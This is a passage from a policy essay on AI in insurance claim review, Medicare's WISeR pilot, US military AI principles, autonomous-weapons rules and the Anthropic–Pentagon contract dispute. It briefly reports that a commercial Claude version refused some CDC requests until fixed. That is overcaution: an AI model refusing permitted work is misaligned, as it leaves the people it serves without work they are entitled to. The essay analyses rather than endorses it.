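| California, SB 1120 | Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the doctor's recommendation. The software may not rely solely on data about groups. | State regulators, who can inspect the software and impose penalties |
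| Texas, SB 815 (2025) | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part. | The state insurance commissioner, who can audit the system at any time |
| Maryland, HB 820 (2025) | Requirements similar to California's. Insurers must also report whether they used AI in their denials. | The state insurance commissioner |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (in force since mid-2026) | A medical director must review each denial individually, use independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. | The state insurance department |

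The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal Medicare agency, explained in 2024 that under its rule, an insurer may use software like nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need nursing care, but may not end coverage because of the estimate alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition. This requirement gives the reviewer a specific task and leaves evidence that an auditor can look for, such as a recent clinical note.

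SB 1120 would also apply to a system like PxDx, because the law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, and reviews after treatment as well as before it. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds could hardly have considered each patient's medical history.

None of these rules sets a minimum time per file or a maximum caseload, so an insurer can still understaff its reviews, and it is up to regulators to find out. The Texas ban on making a denial "partly" by machine sounds the strictest, but it is unclear whether it covers a machine that flags a claim for a doctor. Arizona's wording handles that situation better because it is written for doctors who see a recommendation and requires them to make their own judgement.

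The state laws also leave out many patients. They generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage plans, where federal law takes precedence, or to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the claims. Members of Medicare Advantage plans can appeal a denial, but the Minnesota ruling shows how hard it is for them to sue over how an insurer made the decision.

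### The case for automated review

Doctors paid for each service have an incentive to provide too many, and some unnecessary treatments are dangerous as well as expensive. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that it was meant to stop payment for unneeded or even harmful care. He argued that everyone benefits when health care costs less, and that reading every file would require hiring many more doctors, which also costs money. Two tired reviewers may disagree about a claim, while software applies the same criteria every time, whether those criteria are good or bad.

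The strongest argument for letting software approve clear cases is speed. Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests in 2023 and denied 3.2 million, according to Potter. At five minutes each, reading every request would take more than 4 million hours, while reading only the denials would take about 267,000. If software approved the clear cases immediately, most patients would not have to wait, and doctors could concentrate on the requests that might be denied. This would take them somewhat more than 267,000 hours, because they should approve some of the requests that the software flags.

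California's law permits this division of labour because it stops software from denying care but not from approving it. A wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, whereas the insurer loses money on a wrong approval. The law is also starting to require faster decisions. Undark (2026) reports that deadlines for answering prior authorisation requests took effect in January 2026 for most public-sector health plans, and that private insurers have promised to require approval for fewer services.

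### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has rarely used prior authorisation. In 2023 it applied to less than 1 percent of spending on outpatient and doctors' services, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot of broader prior authorisation, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers low in value or prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators.

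CMS chose a different technology company for each of six states and invited the companies to use AI. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) explains that doctors may skip the prior authorization request, but Medicare will then review the claim after treatment.

The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, contrasts this with the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims, which are paid for the cost of their reviews. The pilot has three main safeguards:

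- A human clinician must review every denial.
- A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.
- CMS reduces the pay of companies that score poorly on quality.

The second safeguard depends on patients appealing. In Medicare Advantage, they appeal about 12 percent of denials and win more than 80 percent of those appeals. At the same rates, 1,000 WISeR denials would lead to 120 appeals and about 96 reversals, so the company would keep its share for the other 904. Some of those denials would be correct, but the company would also be paid for any wrong ones that nobody appealed. Paying a fixed fee for each review would remove this incentive to deny, though it would also give the companies less reason to look for waste.

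The first months went badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for CMS's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. Cohen (2026) writes in EFF's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. Later releases included CMS's letters to four of the six companies. In February, 459 patients in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" in Washington and threatened to withhold payment from the Ohio company, whose online portal was late.

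The New Jersey company took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review. The letters show that the regulator was doing its job, and Hanson notes that they do not prove that anyone lost necessary care. But 16 hospitals in Washington reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two weeks. Having a clinician review each denial does not help patients who are still waiting for a decision.

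*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials is hard to interpret without the number of requests, and neither the denials nor the wait shows how carefully the clinicians reviewed the cases. Judging that would require CMS to publish the reviewers' caseloads and the time they spent on each file.

The evidence that WISeR reduces the use of the services it targets is better. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the six pilot states compared with other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly. The data included patients who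 were not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

The study does not show how much of the care that patients missed was necessary. It also does not show that AI caused the fall, since doctors may order fewer injections whenever they have to ask permission, even if a clerk handles the request on paper. CMS officials could reasonably count the result as a success if most of these treatments were wasteful, but the same figures would also include patients whose doctors gave up on the paperwork.

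In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that leaves the pilot running and expires on 11 December 2026. CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services in later years.

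## Responsible AI in the US military

An armed force may lawfully kill some of the people its AI affects, whereas hospitals and aid agencies exist to help those people, and an insurer owes its members at least what their policies promise. Unlike many aid agencies and insurers, an armed force also has binding law on how it treats people, long professional training, and commanders who can punish disobedience. Mittelstadt argued that medicine's principles work because medicine has a common aim, professional norms, proven methods and accountability. The US military has its own version of all four, so its AI principles help to test whether these features are enough to protect people.

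### From the general principles to the Pentagon's five

The US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, adopted five AI principles in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, had proposed them in *AI Principles* (2019) after a 15-month study. The Board consulted more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers and arms control activists, and tested its drafts against classified intelligence on possible uses of AI in war.

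The Board built its principles on the law of war, the treaties and customs that govern armed conflict. It requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. The Board did not intend its principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities". Under the ICRC's policy for its own use of AI, by comparison, staff are to reject a system whose safeguards are inadequate.

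The Pentagon changed the Board's wording before adopting it. The Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* sets out most of the final text, and AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reproduces the rest.

| Principle | Closest general principle | What the Pentagon adopted | Main change from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Accountability, human oversight | Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Adds "care", drops responsibility for "outcomes" |
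| Equitable | Fairness | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | "Avoid" becomes "minimize"; drops "harm to persons" |
| Traceable | Transparency | Relevant personnel understand the technology; methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit | Covers all relevant personnel, not only technical experts |
| Reliable | Robustness and safety | Explicit, well-defined uses, with testing throughout a system's life | "Robustness" becomes "effectiveness" |
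| Governable | Safety, human oversight | Ability to avoid unintended consequences and to shut a system down | Drops the reference to "escalatory" behaviour |

Some of these changes made the principles firmer. "Should" became "will" throughout, and commanders and operators, like engineers, now need to understand a system as far as their jobs require. But the changes also removed two of the Board's phrases, one that made people answerable for outcomes as well as use, and one that named harm to persons as the reason to worry about bias.

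The Pentagon's reliability principle, like intended use in medical device law, ties testing to a declared purpose. But a device maker has to convince an outside reviewer, while the Pentagon declares the purpose, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

The Defense Innovation Board's longer *DIB AI Principles supporting document* divides responsibility into three layers. Officials answer for designing, buying and testing a system. Commanders and operators answer for using it in combat, and can answer for that use only if they know enough about how the system behaves. After the fighting, military courts can punish individuals, and the United States can be held responsible under international law for wrongful acts. The Board also warned that suppliers might take more risks if the government agreed to cover their liability. The document explains accountability much more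 fully than the OECD does, but it offers no procedure that an injured civilian could start.

### Why "equitable" and not "fair"

The Board avoided the word "fair" because, in its account of military thinking, fights should not be fair. The Pentagon wants an advantage so large that nobody attacks the United States, and a principle of fairness might seem to forbid that. The Board also pointed out that the military already intends to harm its adversaries when this is legal and ethical, and that using AI does not change this.

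The Board therefore expected the principle to matter more outside combat. One of its examples is software that learns from biased personnel records to select people for promotion. Another is a secret formula that Idaho used to allocate disability benefits. In 2016 a judge ruled that the programme arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, and an examination of the formula found flawed data and statistical errors. Jordan's poverty formula raised similar problems, but the Idaho claimants could take theirs to court. The Board wanted military personnel to be able to dispute evaluations made with such tools.

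The Board held that some bias is desirable in combat, where a system should favor hitting enemy combatants and avoid harming civilians. This reading is sensible because targeting soldiers and civilians alike would be a war crime. Errors that fall unevenly on different groups of civilians are a harder problem.

Suppose a model identifies military trucks in aerial images. It mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for military ones in the region that supplied its training data, but 4 percent in a region where farmers drive old army trucks. With 500 civilian trucks in each region, it would wrongly flag 5 in the first and 20 in the second. The law of war judges commanders on the information available at the time, so a commander who did not know about the higher error rate could attack a farmer by mistake without breaking the law. A duty to look for bias beforehand would add protection in such cases.

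The adopted wording is broad enough to include the farmers, but only the Pentagon can apply it to them. A farmer would not know that a model had flagged his truck, whereas a sergeant passed over by the promotion software at least knows that she was not promoted, and would have somewhere to complain if the Pentagon followed the Board's advice.

### What "traceable" requires compared with "transparent"

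The Defense Innovation Board chose "traceable" to match the OECD principles, which the United States had approved in May 2019. But the OECD uses the word under accountability, and its separate principle of transparency concerns people outside the organisation. The Board put traceability, an internal requirement, where general lists of AI principles put transparency.

For the Board, traceability has two parts. During development, engineers document where the data came from, who collected it and why, and which uses would be unsuitable. After deployment, the Pentagon logs who used the system and for what purpose. It can also review the system after an operation, or regularly give the system hypothetical cases to see whether its behaviour has changed. The Board acknowledged that small devices at the front may not have room to store all this data.

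Such records could help an investigator find out whether an unlawful strike began with bad data, a faulty model or a reckless officer. They are more useful for this than a public notice that the army uses AI. Secrecy is partly justified, since an enemy who knew a model's weaknesses could exploit them, but it means outsiders depend on the Pentagon to investigate itself and publish what it finds. Patients were in a similar position under HTI-1, the US rule on hospital software, although the hospital they depended on was trying to treat them.

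### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The principle of responsibility takes its main phrase from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which had a major revision in 2023. As the Defense Innovation Board quotes it, the directive requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A comparative lawyer would expect this borrowing from existing practice.

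The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Under the 2023 version, most such weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that:

- realistic tests show that the weapon works as intended, including against an enemy who adapts
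- it will complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions
- lawyers have reviewed whether it complies with the law of war

Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles, do not need this senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive it in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

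A commander might exercise human judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit, without approving each target. The United States told other governments in 2016 that it had chosen the word "appropriate" because no single standard would suit every weapon. The right level of human judgment depends on factors such as the weapon's task, the operator's controls and whether civilians are nearby. The argument for flexibility is reasonable, since a missile defence system that waited for a human decision might respond too late to save the crew. But flexibility also makes it hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a given level was inappropriate.

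The directive's stated purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that hit people or objects commanders did not intend to target, or that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. It therefore protects civilians, allied soldiers and American troops from malfunctioning weapons. If a commander intends the attack, people in the target area have to rely on the law of war for protection.

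Software that only advises people is mostly outside the directive. The Board noted that the directive does not address AI unrelated to weapon systems, so a program that suggests targets to an officer might not need the senior review, even if the officer accepted nearly every suggestion. As with the FDA's exemption for advice that a clinician can check, the product gets less scrutiny because a person is expected to judge its output, even though automation bias can weaken that judgment.

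### The ICRC's reading of human control

The ICRC starts from the same law of war but reaches a stricter conclusion. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it argued that the law places duties on people, who must judge whether a particular attack is lawful. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where. Before it strikes, a soldier may surrender or a school bus may drive into the area, and either could make the attack unlawful.

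The ICRC therefore called for new binding rules. They would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the targets and the duration, area and situations of use, for example by excluding places where civilians are present. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

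| Question | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC position |
|---|---|---|
| How much human control? | Whatever is appropriate to the weapon and situation | Enough for the user to make the judgments the law requires about an attack |
| May an autonomous weapon target people? | Yes, after review | No |
| Who decides whether the control is adequate? | Pentagon officials | States, through a treaty that binds them all |

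The United States has long preferred non-binding standards and its own reviews to a new treaty. Its best argument is that a precise machine may kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier, so banning autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC partly accommodates this argument by allowing autonomous weapons to be used against military objects under strict limits. But it also objects on ethical grounds to leaving decisions about life and death to machines, and greater accuracy would not resolve that objection.

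The ICRC and the Pentagon derive very different duties from the same body of law, which is consistent with Legrand's view. The ICRC visits prisoners and treats the wounded on every side, while the Pentagon has to win wars and bring its own troops home. The ICRC cannot impose its interpretation of the law on any army.

### The January 2026 strategy

For several years the Pentagon added to its principles. The Department of the Air Force lists a 2021 memo on responsible AI and a later plan to implement it. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth changed direction with an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) that aims to make the military an "AI-first" force.

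The strategy redefines responsible AI in one paragraph, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". It bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose usage policies may limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and ordered them to align existing AI policy with the strategy.

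Unlike the 2020 principles, which mainly bound the Pentagon's own personnel, this version of responsible AI mainly binds suppliers. It protects military users from models that refuse or distort answers. This is a real concern, since in 2025 a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, until the company helped fix the problem.

The strategy neither repeals nor mentions the five principles, but several of its orders conflict with them in practice:

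- Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, while the principle of reliability depends on testing.
- He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test each version.
- He planned to give leading models to three million military and civilian personnel. It is hard to see how a general assistant for so many people could have "explicit, well-defined uses".
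- He created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The five principles and Directive 3000.09 are both Pentagon policy, so they could be among them, although the strategy names neither.

Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An army that falls behind may lose soldiers and wars, but the people most at risk from a badly aligned model include foreign civilians, who have no say in that trade-off.

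The law of war did not change in January 2026, and no secretary can waive it. The principles were supposed to add to it, for example by having people check models for bias before anyone relied on them. The Board had needed 15 months and more than 100 experts to draft them, and the Pentagon's leadership could override much of what they added with a six-page memo. The chain of command makes military rules effective, and it also spreads policy changes quickly.

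### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a conflict with Anthropic, which makes Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the negotiations. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

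In emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

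The Pentagon's case was more about authority than about the two uses. The local station WFMD quoted its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". When Hegseth met Amodei, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never have a veto. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* includes a post by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, who made the argument most directly by saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

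Even if neither side wanted the two uses, a contract prohibiting them could cause disagreement, because the two sides may not have meant the same thing by them. Directive 3000.09 allows a weapon to choose its own targets after a commander activates it, and that activation arguably counts as human involvement. The Pentagon also had good reason not to want to depend on a supplier's interpretation of such terms during an operation. SAFE AI similarly advises aid agencies to stay independent of their suppliers, but that independence is meant to protect the people the agencies serve. In the Pentagon's case, it would remove two restrictions that an outsider had added for the benefit of others.

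Those restrictions were weak. The ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, so Anthropic too had defined the protected person narrowly. The company could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the terms through the software. It could do little more than object and refuse a new contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could expose the government to sabotage or spying. He made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it under each law in a different court.

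On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

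On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report that quotes the opinion, explains that this law defines risk more broadly, to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that no bad motive is needed. Anthropic argued that it could not switch Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

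The majority's point about training is strong, because a supplier's values do affect how its next model behaves, but it would apply to every AI company. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

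While the litigation continued, the Pentagon planned to replace Claude in classified work, as Vincent (2026) reported in September in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent reported later that month that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

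Comparative law suggested that a weak principle gains force when an outsider can invoke it. Anthropic was an outsider with a contract, lawyers and access to the courts, but it was suing over its own exclusion. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon uses AI responsibly, or whether people under surveillance or in a target area have enough protection. A final victory for Anthropic would not settle those questions either, because the California court accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. The Pentagon could still choose to buy only from companies that agree to any lawful use.
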